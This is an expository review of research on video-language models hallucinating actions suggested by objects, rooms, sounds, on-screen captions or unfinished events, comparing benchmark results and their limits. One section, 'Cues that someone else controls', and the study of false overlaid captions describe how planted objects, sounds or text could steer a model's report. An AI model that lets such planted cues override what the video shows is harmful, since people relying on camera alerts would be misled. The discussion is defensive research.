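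Showing Qwen3-VL-8B more frames did not help it reject absent actions. With two frames per clip, it scored 32 percent on present actions and 74 percent on absent ones, because it denied most actions whether or not they took place. With 32 frames, it scored 75 percent on present actions and 48 percent on absent ones, and with 128 frames, 76 and 44 percent. Across this range, it chose the typical wrong action on 27 to 33 percent of the multiple-choice questions. So the problem is not just that the sampled frames miss the important moment.

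Puhan, Kiran and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Missing Expected Events in Temporal Grounding with Opposite-Action Videos*, found a similar effect with a different task. They gave seven models a sentence describing an event and asked when it happened in a Charades video, with the option of reporting that it did not happen. They kept the sentence the same and changed the video. All seven models detected a missing event less often when the video showed someone doing something else with the same object than when it showed no action with that object. In some of the videos without such an action, the object may not have appeared, which would have made the event's absence easier to detect. The experiment therefore shows that models do worse without that clue, but not that the object made them infer the action.

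### Generic actions

Qwen3-VL-8B made mistakes less often about actions closely tied to an object, such as drinking from a cup, than about actions with lower PMI, although one would expect the opposite. Among absent actions that were highly probable given the object, the model correctly rejected 67.3 percent of those with high PMI, 21.9 percent of those with medium PMI and 30.3 percent of those with low PMI. The actions with lower PMI are generic ones, such as picking up and putting down, which people do with many kinds of objects.

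*MoHallBench* suggests that an action specific to an object has a distinctive appearance, so the model needs stronger visual evidence before it affirms the action. Picking something up fits almost any scene and leaves few visible traces that could confirm it or rule it out, so the model relies on its prior. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show why the medium group did worse than the low one.

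Another possibility is that many of the generic actions took place but annotators didn't label them. Someone who drinks from a cup has usually picked it up, but an annotator might record only the drinking. Puhan and colleagues excluded 14 Charades videos from their test because the labels included taking, putting down, throwing or tidying an object but omitted holding it, which those actions require. *MoHallBench* describes its distractors as absent from the video but mentions manual checks only for other parts of the benchmark.

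Missing labels would have to be extremely common, however, to produce a gap this large. Suppose that Qwen3-VL-8B rejects truly absent generic actions as often as it rejects specific ones, 67.3 percent of the time, and recognizes every generic action that is present but unlabelled. Its score would fall to 21.9 percent only if about two thirds of the supposedly absent actions in the medium group were present, since 0.673 × (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.22. In the low group, more than half would have to be present.

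Puhan and colleagues found far fewer errors in their own check. People watched 50 videos of other actions with the same object and judged the action in question to be absent from 47, an error rate of 6 percent. Those videos had passed a stricter filter, which also searched the written scripts and descriptions for the action, so the error rate in *MoHallBench* could well be higher, though it is unlikely to be close to two thirds. Missing labels probably account for some of the apparent hallucinations of generic actions, but most of the gap seems to be real, at least for this one model.

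### Captions and generated videos

All of these tests suggest an action to the model by asking about it, whereas a model that writes a description unprompted has to come up with the wrong action itself. Liu and Wan (2023), in *Models See Hallucinations*, had three graduate students check computer-generated captions for 300 videos, and they found factual errors in 56 percent of the sentences. For videos of varied activities, 38.1 percent of the errors concerned actions, as in a caption that says a woman is dancing with a dog. For cooking videos, 92.3 percent concerned objects.

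The captioning programs were older and simpler than current vision-language models, so the 56 percent is weak evidence about today's systems. Huang and colleagues' survey presents the dancing as an action inferred from objects that often appear together, but Liu and Wan only sorted the errors by type. They did not test what caused the errors, including whether the dog prompted the dancing.

Generated video can show an object behaving in a way that no training video would. *VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,233 questions about 987 AI-generated videos. In one video, a watermelon explodes when someone shoots it and then becomes whole again. Models tended to answer based on what usually happens when someone shoots a watermelon, and missed the reassembly. Of the 20 models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-32B did best, answering 51.4 percent of the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered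 49.8 percent correctly and GPT-4o 45.5 percent.

These scores are low partly because the question writers looked for content that models would get wrong. The questions also cover physics and common sense in general, and many don't involve human actions. But the watermelon example shows that an object can suggest an outcome as well as an action, and that a model may report the expected outcome even when the video shows a different one.

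## Places, sounds and written words that suggest an action

A place can suggest an action even when nobody is in it. The empty mountain where video models reported skiing or snowboarding comes from UNSCENE, a benchmark Bae and colleagues built to measure how places mislead these models. Another of its videos shows an ice hockey rink with no people, but existing models answered that there were people in the background or that a team was playing a game.

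UNSCENE consists of 1,320 YouTube videos that the researchers collected and labelled by hand. Of these, 601 show places with nobody in them. The other 719 show actions in places where they are unusual, such as boxing in a library, parkour in a restroom or kicking a ball on a basketball court.

Each video needs a wrong answer that the setting makes plausible, so the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI language model, the name of the place but not the video, and asked for four likely actions. For the basketball court, it suggested dunking, throwing a ball, doing a lay-up and dribbling. The researchers picked one suggestion at random and wrote two yes-or-no questions, one based on the video's true label and one on the suggestion. For the unusual videos, they also wrote a pair of questions about the place, because video models infer places from actions too, and existing models had described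 the library as a boxing ring.

A model gets credit only if it answers both linked questions correctly. Random guessing would score 25 percent, but a model that always answers yes scores zero, so scores can fall below chance. The table shows the results for five small open models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Action, empty place | Action, unusual place | Place, unusual place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
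| Video-ChatGPT | 15.3% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Chat-UniVi | 6.7% | 22.5% | 23.4% | 17.5% |
| VideoChat | 33.6% | 22.1% | 24.2% | 26.6% |
| ST-LLM | 24.8% | 44.4% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| VideoChat2 | 30.8% | 42.0% | 51.0% | 41.3% |

The scores are low, but a model can fail a pair without hallucinating an action. When shown the parkour in the restroom, VideoChat2 answered that nobody was doing parkour. The restroom may have made parkour seem unlikely, or the model may not have recognized the movement. Because failures like this count too, VideoChat2 accepted the suggested action in at most 58 percent of the action pairs for unusual places, the share it failed. Some suggestions may also have been true, since someone who kicks a ball around a basketball court might well throw it too.

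UNSCENE also has no matching videos of the actions in their usual places, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the place and how much to weak action recognition in general. The empty places are better evidence of the place's effect, because a model that reports skiing in one can't have misread anyone's movements.

### A benchmark that looks easier

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *EventHallusion*, report much higher scores on a benchmark with a similar purpose. GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model from 2024, answered 91.9 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The benchmark has 400 mostly short videos and 711 questions, and the videos are of three kinds:

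- a rare event from start to finish, such as people standing in the traffic lane while a car drives over the crosswalk;
- a mixture of ordinary and rare events, such as a woman on a paddleboard who falls into the water;
- an ordinary event, with a question about a different ordinary event.

Three annotators had to agree that an event was rare, but the benchmark doesn't separate places from objects. In one example, two models reported that a girl was riding a bicycle. The researchers attribute this to the presence of a person and a bicycle.

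Part of the difference in scores comes from the scoring rule, because EventHallusion scores each question separately. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the best of the eight open models, answered 64.8 percent of the questions correctly. If its errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get both questions of a pair right about 42 percent of the time (0.648 × 0.648), which is close to VideoChat2's average on UNSCENE.

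The same calculation would leave GPT-4o at 84 percent, so the scoring rule can't explain its result. GPT-4o is probably a better model than the five in the UNSCENE table. EventHallusion also tested two of those five, and both did badly. Video-ChatGPT answered 36.4 percent of the questions correctly and VideoChat2 answered 32.8 percent, the lowest score of all eleven models. VideoChat2 therefore did better on UNSCENE, even though UNSCENE requires two correct answers for each point.

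Models that readily say no also have an advantage on EventHallusion. For the first and third kinds of video, the yes-or-no questions ask about events that did not happen, so a model that always said no would get all of them right. Models with a yes-bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the input shows, do badly on these questions. ShareGPT4Video correctly answered only 6.9 percent of the misleading questions about ordinary videos, but 67.9 percent of the questions about mixed videos. Some of the mixed-video questions ask whether anything unexpected happened, and the correct answer to those is presumably yes. GPT-4o got 100 percent and 92.8 percent on the same two groups, so it wasn't saying no to everything.

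GPT-4o did much worse when no question pointed it to an event. When models were asked only to describe the videos with rare events in detail, GPT-4o did best and was correct 48.0 percent of the time. The best open model, VILA, was correct 18.5 percent of the time. These figures may include descriptions that left out the rare event without inventing a common one. GPT-4o also graded the descriptions, including its own. Despite these limits, the results are relevant to camera alerts, which are closer to these descriptions than to yes-or-no answers.

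### Rooms compared with objects

*MoHallBench* allows a more direct comparison because it tested the same ten models on questions about places and about objects, both based on Charades videos. For the place questions, the researchers counted how often each action occurs in 15 kinds of household space, then asked about actions that are common in the kind of space shown but absent from the clip.

Places misled every model less than objects did. Perception-LM-8B had the highest pair accuracy, which requires correct answers to both linked questions, at 63.1 percent for places and 36.8 percent for objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest, at 26.3 and 17.3 percent. Still, in the multiple-choice questions, all ten models chose an absent action typical of the room more often than a randomly chosen one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 10.8 and 2.7 percent.

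As with objects, the room had more influence when it was more strongly associated with the action. The next table groups the absent actions by their share of all labelled actions in the room, P(a | s), and shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected them.

| P(a \| s) | Correct, direct question | Correct, negated question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.016 | 89.4% | 43.0% | 66.2% |
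| 0.016 to 0.031 | 68.9% | 43.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.031 to 0.047 | 62.6% | 32.6% | 47.6% |
| 0.047 to 0.063 | 47.6% | 49.6% | 48.6% |

For rooms, accuracy fell from the first group to the last on the direct questions but rose slightly on the negated ones. For objects, it fell on both. The evidence that a stronger association causes more errors is therefore weaker for rooms than for objects.

Rooms may mislead less because they predict actions less well. People do many things in a kitchen, and cooking makes up only 3.9 percent of the labelled actions there, although this is about six times its share overall. The highest share for any action in any room is about 6 percent, whereas sitting makes up nearly all of the actions with a chair. A model that relied on these frequencies would be much less likely to report cooking whenever it saw a kitchen than sitting whenever it saw a chair.

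If this is the whole explanation, a room and an object that make an action equally probable should mislead a model equally. The ranges of shares for rooms and objects barely overlap, but the nearest comparison suggests that rooms mislead at least as much as objects. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 48.6 percent of the time about actions that make up 5 to 6 percent of those in the room, and 57.3 percent of the time about actions that make up 5 to 28 percent of those done with the object. These shares aren't fully comparable, because an object's actions are divided among a few verbs, while a room's are divided among everything that people do there.

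Another possible reason is that questions about rooms are easier to reject. "Opening a refrigerator" requires a refrigerator, and a clip filmed in a kitchen may not show one. In the object questions, the person in the clip is always doing something with the object, so a model can't rule out the action by noticing that the object is missing. *MoHallBench* doesn't test this explanation.

Among the absent actions most probable in a room, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected 66.6 percent of those especially tied to the room (high PMI), 60.6 percent of the middle group, and 41.7 percent of the more generic ones. The same pattern appeared for objects, but it was less regular.

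These results are consistent with the low scores on UNSCENE. Charades shows people doing ordinary things at home, so the true action usually suits the room about as well as the false one. By contrast, boxing is very unlikely in a library, so relying on the place can lead a model both to reject the true action and to accept a false one.

### Sounds from outside the picture

A microphone picks up things the camera can't see. If a dog barks behind a fence, the recording is good evidence that a dog is nearby, but a model that describes the dog as visible is wrong. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sounds lead models to make this kind of mistake.

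The researchers used 2,136 short videos and replaced the soundtrack of 1,030 with one from another video, so much of what a model hears in those videos is not in the picture. GPT-4 used written captions and automatic labels to sort the contents of each video into things that were visible, audible or both, and people checked its work. The 1,136 questions asked whether an object or event was visible. The answer was yes for half of them, and in the other half the object or event could be heard but not seen.

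The test covered six models that accept both video and sound. The best, PandaGPT, answered 58.5 percent of the questions correctly. Four others scored between 50 and 54 percent, about what guessing would give, and one of them, Video-LLaMA, answered yes 99.9 percent of the time. X-InstructBLIP scored 18.1 percent, so far below guessing that it may have had some other difficulty with the task.

The researchers removed the sound and asked the same questions again to test whether it had caused the errors. Five of the six models did better. PandaGPT rose to 65.0 percent and OneLLM from 53.7 to 76.5 percent. OneLLM had not been trained on sound and video together, which may explain much of its trouble with the combination. Video-LLaMA still answered yes to every question. PLLaVA, which takes only video, scored 81.5 percent, so most of the questions can be answered from the video alone.

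Unlike UNSCENE, this experiment changes the cue while keeping the pictures and questions the same, so it is better evidence that the cue causes errors, but it doesn't show exactly how. The models may treat a sound as proof that its source is visible, or the combined input may confuse them more generally. In support of the second explanation, Kim and colleagues found that all six models did better with written descriptions of the video and sound than with the recordings.

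The weakness also seems fixable, at least on this test. After the researchers trained Video-LLaMA on similar questions and improved how it processes sound, its score rose from 50.1 to 83.9 percent. The retrained model scored 85.2 percent without the soundtrack, so adding sound now lowered its score by only about one point.

*AVHBench* covers many kinds of objects and events, but it leaves out speech and reports no separate score for human actions. Huang and colleagues nevertheless class it as a test of actions hallucinated from background sounds, and a sound can easily suggest an action. If a camera records hammering while a man stands beside a fence, for example, a model might report that he is hammering when the sound is coming from next door. Google's home cameras now use sound in their descriptions, but results from these six older research models are weak evidence of how well Gemini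 handles it.

### Words on the screen

Many videos contain writing, such as captions, shop signs and slogans on clothing. Zhang and colleagues blurred the captions in the EventHallusion videos so that models could not use them. *When Text Hijacks Vision* instead adds false captions to test whether models' answers follow them.

The study uses 6,057 samples, each with a four-option multiple-choice question. Some videos have no added text, some have text that agrees with the picture, and some have text that contradicts it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the contradictory text to support one of the wrong answers, and the researchers drew it onto every frame. In one video, a person is securing wooden beams, but models answered that the person was cutting metal when the added text said so.

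The table gives the percentage of questions that models answered correctly when the text contradicted the video, for each of the three video collections.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |

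Random guessing would score 25 percent. The two smaller Qwen models scored well below this on TemporalBench, which shows that the text led them to a particular wrong answer, because a model that only found the videos hard would do no worse than guessing. Larger models do better, but Qwen3-VL-235B, with about 29 times as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-8B, still chose a wrong answer about half the time or more.

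These scores combine questions about actions with questions about objects, positions and the order or number of events, so the rate for actions alone could be higher or lower. They also don't show how many questions the models would have missed without the added text. On VideoMME, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 74.1 percent without added text to 58.8 percent with contradictory text, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 42.7 to 7.1 percent. The 7.1 percent is far below the 28.4 percent in the main results, so the size of the effect on the smallest model is uncertain.

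Trusting a caption is often reasonable, because most captions are true and the words "cutting metal" can help a viewer who can't tell what tool someone is holding. By Bayes' rule, a viewer should give the text less weight as the picture gets clearer and as the conflict between them becomes more obvious. To test the effect of conflict, the researchers rated each contradiction from 1, for a loosely related false detail, to 5, for a complete reversal of what the video shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the text better when the contradiction was stronger. The open models resisted it less well, which suggests that they weren't checking the words against the picture.

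### Cues that someone else controls

Most of the mistakes described so far are accidents, like those involving the package on the step and the empty mountain. But anyone who can put an object, a sound or a sentence in range of a camera can deliberately influence what a model reports, without access to the software or knowledge of how the model works. They only need to know what people usually do with such objects or in such places.

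A cue might lead a model to report something that never happened, as with the skiing, or to mistake one real event for another, as when a model described securing beams as cutting metal. The second error is probably more serious for a security camera, because someone reading the alert would see nothing unusual and have no reason to watch the video.

None of these studies tested a deliberate attempt to fool a camera in use. The false captions appeared on every frame, whereas a sign held up on a porch would be smaller, might be visible only briefly, and could be recognized as a sign. *AVHBench* took its mismatched sounds from unrelated videos. The results show that such cues can change a model's answers, but not how reliably someone could use them to produce a particular false report.

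Even so, such a description should not trigger anything important by itself. A false report of a delivery does little harm if it only turns on the porch light, but before unlocking a door, the system should require confirmation from something the visitor can't control, such as the delivery company's record that a courier has arrived.

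## Steps of an action that were never shown

Suppose a clip shows a diver leaving the board and turning in the air, and ends before she reaches the water. A model that reports her entering the water is almost certainly right about the dive, but the clip does not show that step. The cue here is the first part of the same event, so the model may have recognized the movement correctly and then added the step that normally follows.

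*MoHallBench* tests this with 11 sports, each of which nearly always ends the same way. Gymnasts and jumpers land, throwers let go of the object, and divers enter the water. Labels in the source videos mark where each step begins, so the researchers could cut clips just before the ending. They asked models whether the video showed the ending, for both the complete and the shortened clip, using the same direct and negated question forms as in the tests with objects and rooms.

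For diving, they also made earlier cuts. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered that the entry into the water was missing.

| Share of the dive shown | Correct, direct question | Correct, negated question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.7% | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| 20% | 45.0% | 63.3% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 41.4% | 27.6% |
| 40% | 3.1% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
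| 60% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The researchers count the first 30 percent of the dive as the takeoff. When shown only this part, the model already answered the direct question wrongly for 86 percent of the clips.

A general tendency to say yes can't explain this, because it would have produced just as many errors at 10 percent. The pool can't explain it either if it was in view from the start, though cameras often follow a diver down, so the water may have filled more of the picture in the longer clips. The early cuts also avoid a possible weakness of the main test, where a label placed a few frames late could leave a glimpse of the splash in the clip. At the halfway point the splash hasn't happened yet, and the average score had already fallen to 5.9 percent.

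The next table covers all 11 sports, with the cut just before the ending. Pair accuracy gives credit when a model answers the same question correctly for both the complete and the shortened clip, averaged over the two forms. (The paper's definition allows another reading, but its other scores fit only this one.)

| Model | Wrong yes to the direct question | Correct, negated question | Pair accuracy | Ending invented in a description |
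|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier2-7B | 52.3% | 12.4% | 29.1% | 5.7% |
| Perception-LM-8B | 79.6% | 54.4% | 22.3% | 53.7% |
| VideoLlama3-7B | 86.7% | 25.5% | 18.1% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.0% | 24.9% | 11.5% | 57.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 74.3% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100.0% | 84.5% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 85.7% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 36.0% |
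| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 99.2% | 10.4% | 5.5% | 66.2% |

Only Tarsier2 exceeded the 25 percent pair accuracy expected from guessing. It answered all four questions about an ending correctly just 9.3 percent of the time.

The results for the negated question are erratic. MiniCPM-V-4.5 got 96.8 percent right on the shortened clips, but only because it answers yes to nearly everything. For 86 percent of the complete clips, it also answered that the video showed no one performing the final step. LLaVA-Video, Molmo2 and Qwen2.5-VL almost never answered yes to a negated question, whatever the clip contained. Some of the low scores therefore reflect trouble with negation, and the direct question is a better test for these three models.

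### Describing the clip instead

The last column comes from a different task, in which the researchers asked each model to describe the sequence of actions in the shortened clips. The prompt didn't mention the ending. All ten models invented the ending less often than they said yes to the direct question, and the difference was large for Tarsier2, at 5.7 against 52.3 percent.

One likely reason is that the yes-or-no question includes the missing step. Tarsier2's developers also designed it for detailed video description, so it may have learned to end its description where the video ends. But a model would also get a low rate if it seldom mentioned endings at all, and the researchers don't report how often the models mentioned endings that the clips did show.

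The rate in descriptions matters more for camera alerts, but a user may then ask whether the person landed, and Tarsier2 gets that kind of question wrong about half the time.

### Whether "diving" includes the splash

In English, a viewer can fairly say that a person is diving before there is any splash. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) explains the distinction. If a boy was running, then he ran, but a carpenter who was building a gazebo may never have built one. Similarly, "she is diving" can be true of someone in mid-air without implying that she has reached the water.

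The wording of the test mostly avoids the problem, because the question names the final step, "entering the water", rather than the dive. The AI judge that checked the descriptions also had instructions not to count a partly performed action as finished, and to give the model the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. In a published example of an error, the model wrote that the diver entered the water "with minimal splash", which the clip did not show.

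People say that a plane is landing well before its wheels touch the runway, so it may be fair to answer yes when asked whether a gymnast coming down towards the mat is "landing on the mat". This ambiguity could account for some of the errors in the main test, since six of the 11 sports end with a landing, but *MoHallBench* has no separate results for those six. It hardly explains the answers about divers who were still taking off.

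Language models make a similar mistake with text alone. Ma and Miyao gave seven open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 100 sentences like the one about the gazebo and asked whether statements such as "the carpenter built the gazebo" were true, false or unknown. They told the models to reason strictly and not to rely on common sense. Six of the models answered "true" at least 94 percent of the time, and the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 53 percent of the time. When the sentence added that something had interrupted the work, such as a storm destroying the frame, the models still answered "true" in 46 to 75 percent of cases.

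Explaining the grammatical rule in the prompt cut Qwen2.5-7B's errors on the unfinished actions from 53 to 9 percent. But it also made the model less likely to infer "she ran" from "she was running", and its accuracy on such sentences fell from 97 to 72 percent. Video models contain language models of this kind, which may cause part of their error, although Ma and Miyao did not test any video models.

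### How well people do

*MoHallBench* has no human scores. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest thing to a human baseline in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They cut a key action out of 100 first-person videos. For one task, five students and several models had to choose the correct sequence of actions in the edited videos from four options. For the other, they had to describe what was visible without filling in missing steps.

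| | Choosing the sequence | Describing only what is visible |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano | 64% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32% | 18% |

Describing was the harder task for every model here, so Tarsier2's low rate of invented endings doesn't show that descriptions are generally safer. Descriptions were also graded much more strictly. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rejected a description if it contained any detail missing from a reference summary, so Gemini's 62 percent failure rate includes errors unrelated to the removed action.

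The same applies to the 22 percent of failures among people. Sethuraman and colleagues do report that the students sometimes described an expected action they hadn't seen, as people in memory experiments report a kick that the film left out. Even so, people did far better than the best model in this test.

### The step before and the step after

An action can also suggest another that usually comes before or after it. Someone who opens a refrigerator, for example, will usually close it. *MoHallBench* counted which of 151 household actions follow one another in the Charades videos, then cut clips so that an action expected before or after another was missing. In 14 of the 15 cases where someone opened a book, the next action was closing it.

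All ten models did worse at denying these missing steps than at denying actions suggested by an object. Their average scores on missing steps ranged from 20.7 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B to 41.9 percent for Perception-LM-8B, compared with 28 to 51 percent on actions suggested by an object. Perception-LM-8B also had the best pair accuracy, 34.8 percent.

Errors were again more common when the missing action was more strongly expected. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected 40.8 percent of the least expected neighbouring actions, and 22.4, 23.0 and 18.4 percent in the three groups that were increasingly expected. Judging from the percentages, each group appears to have 87 missing actions, which is too few to tell the last three groups apart.

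But everyday actions have less clear boundaries than dives. A clip cut before "closing a door" may still show the door starting to swing, so a few of the apparent errors could be correct answers.

Shuffling the steps avoids that difficulty, because every step stays in the video. Sethuraman and colleagues did this with cooking videos and asked people and models which step came first, which came last and what the whole order was. People answered 94.9 percent of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69.1 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 16.0 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, probably because it gave the recipe's usual order instead of the order shown.

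### Reversed and unfinished actions

*MHBench* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares each action with its opposite and with an unfinished version. Its 1,200 videos cover 20 actions, with 400 videos of each type. For example, one video shows someone rolling a sheet of paper into a tube, another shows someone unrolling it, and a third shows the paper lying on a table or a hand resting on it. The objects are much the same in all three, so a model has to use the movement to tell them apart.

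The researchers first tried the idea on 100 ordinary videos. They made two more versions of each video, one played backwards and one frozen on a single frame, and asked 11 models whether each version showed the original action. No model answered correctly for all three versions of any video.

On the full collection, a model got credit for a video only if it answered two linked questions correctly. The best model, MiniGPT4-Video, scored 33.5 percent, and eight of the 11 scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Many were strongly biased toward one answer. Valley2 was right 97.2 percent of the time when the correct answer was yes and 0.1 percent when it was no. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO had the opposite bias, scoring 13.2 percent when the answer was yes and 81.5 percent when it was no. Kong and colleagues therefore added a three-way choice between the action, its opposite and neither.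 VideoChat2-Mistral did best, with an average F1 score of 50.1 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

These were small models of about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, and the main scores combine opposite and unfinished actions. A model that takes unrolling for rolling has misread a real movement, and Huang and colleagues accordingly list the benchmark under distortion, not fabrication. Some of the unfinished videos contain no movement at all. *MHBench* is therefore weaker evidence than the diving test that models complete an action they have seen begin. (Kong and colleagues also propose a remedy, which compares a model's predictions for a video with its predictions for the same video in reverse.)

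### Events that don't fit the story

A longer video can create expectations about a whole series of events. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when one event doesn't belong. They inserted a clip from another video at the start, middle or end of each of 1,000 videos. The clips had high, medium or low similarity to the video around them, which gave nine versions of each video and 9,000 in all, averaging 199 seconds.

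The most direct test uses 306 false events that the researchers wrote to fit the story. A model gets credit only if it confirms a real event and rejects a false one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 79.6 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.8 and GPT-4o 47.1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.0 percent on similar questions in which the false event came from an unrelated video, but 53.6 percent on this test, so it was much less reliable at rejecting false events that fit the story.

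Gemini 2.5 Flash invented at least one event in 44 percent of its free descriptions, and GPT-4o in 49 percent, when GPT-4o was the judge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge, the order reversed, with 48 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41 percent for GPT-4o. The two models are probably too close to rank.

Most of these inventions may have little to do with the inserted clip. Lee and colleagues compared three small models' descriptions before and after the insertion, and the share of invented events rose only slightly:

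| Model | Original video | With the inserted clip |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 48.3% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.9% | 26.6% |

The models also left out the inserted events more often when the clip was inside a longer video than when they saw it alone. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the omission rate rose from 68.4 to 83.0 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a preference for a coherent story, but the models received eight frames of the clip when it was alone and only one when it was inside the longer video. The smaller number of frames could explain the omissions just as well.

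Models have trouble noticing such breaks, though. In a separate test by Sethuraman and colleagues, people detected 97 percent of disruptions such as cuts, shuffled frames and mixed scenes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 30.6 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected 2.8 percent.

More frames reduced invented events in *NOAH*, although they had not helped Qwen3-VL-8B reject actions suggested by objects. The share of invented events in mPLUG-Owl3's descriptions fell from 36.7 percent with eight frames to 21.5 percent with 64. Eight frames from a video of average length are about 25 seconds apart, so a model has far more to fill in than with an eight-second clip.

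## Testing whether a model can say that nothing happened

Most collections of action videos contain only clips in which the named action takes place. A model can score well on them by noticing a person and a piano and answering "playing the piano", so its score doesn't show what it would answer if the person were only standing nearby. In *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) collected clips to test this. They use the term "action denial" for the ability to answer correctly that an action is not taking place, even though the people, objects and place suggest it.

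### Clips without the action

Their collection, UCF101-AD, covers the 101 actions of UCF-101, where Choi and colleagues could identify most actions from the background alone. Annotators searched YouTube for videos that show the usual people, objects and place for an action but not the movement that defines it. They cut the videos into clips of about seven seconds, checked by hand that the action was absent, and threw out about a fifth of the candidates. They did this without AI models, so no model's biases affected the choice of clips.

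The clips without the action are of two kinds:

- context-only clips, in which nothing like the action happens, such as a person near a piano who isn't playing it;
- different-motion clips, in which people do something else in the same setting, such as dribbling and shooting on a basketball court without dunking.

The test uses 3,549 of these clips and 675 in which the action takes place. For each clip, a model chooses among 11 options. When the action is absent, one option describes it anyway, nine describe unrelated actions, and the correct option is "None of the choices accurately describes this video." When the action is present, the wrong options include similar actions, such as playing the sitar for a clip of someone playing the guitar. A model that guessed at random would score about 9 percent.

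Abdullah and colleagues tested 20 models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Action present | Context only | Different motion | All clips without the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 96.0% | 49.4% | 53.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.6% | 42.6% | 47.8% | 45.7% |
| Ovis2.5-9B, with reasoning | 96.7% | 36.7% | 43.8% | 40.4% |
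| Ovis2.5-9B | 97.5% | 34.5% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 96.4% | 28.9% | 30.7% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.4% | 22.0% | 27.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 20.7% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.3% | 17.2% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Video-R1-7B | 96.0% | 12.7% | 16.3% | 14.6% |

All but two of the models recognized more than 85 percent of the actions that were present, but only VideoLLaMA3-7B correctly rejected more than half of the absent ones. Larger models did better, as the three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL show. Written reasoning helped Ovis2.5-9B but not the others. Video-R1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL, scored about ten points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Abdullah and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to explain what might be happening instead of justifying the answer that nothing is happening.

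Most models did worse on context-only clips than on different-motion clips, which the researchers take as a sign that models rely on objects and places. The wording of the question may also contribute, since it begins, "The video shows a person or a group of people performing an action." This is misleading when the clip shows someone sitting beside a piano, and it could steer a model away from answering "None".

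### The effect of the tempting option

The researchers then replaced the description of the action the scene suggests with one of an unrelated action. All but two of the models now chose "None" at least 83 percent of the time, so most of them can pick that option but fail to when the list contains a description that fits the scene. The number of options matters much less. Cutting the options from 11 to four changed the scores of the nine configurations tested by about eight points at most, some up and some down.

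A test in *MoHallBench* gave a similar result with different videos. It uses pairs of similar-looking clips from the same video, where only one clip in each pair shows the action. For each clip, the model chooses between that action, two random actions and "None of these". Qwen3-VL-8B chose the action for 98 percent of the clips that showed it, but also for 78.6 percent of the clips that didn't.

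Another version of the UCF101-AD test replaced "None" with a longer statement that the scene may contain cues for the action but the person isn't doing it. Ovis2.5-9B's score rose from 34.1 to 74.7 percent, while VideoLLaMA3-7B's hardly changed. The gain is hard to interpret because the statement stands out from the other options. Abdullah and colleagues also report this version only for clips where the statement is the correct answer, so a model that always picked the longest option would get a perfect score.

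They also asked yes-or-no questions about the same clips, such as "Is a person or group of people playing a piano?" The models ranked very differently on these. VideoLLaMA3-7B, the best model on the multiple-choice test, scored lowest, at 36.8 percent. Oryx-7B, which had scored 22.1 percent on the multiple-choice test, scored highest, at 79.5 percent. Across all the configurations, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.3, which could easily be chance but is no evidence that the two formats measure the same ability.

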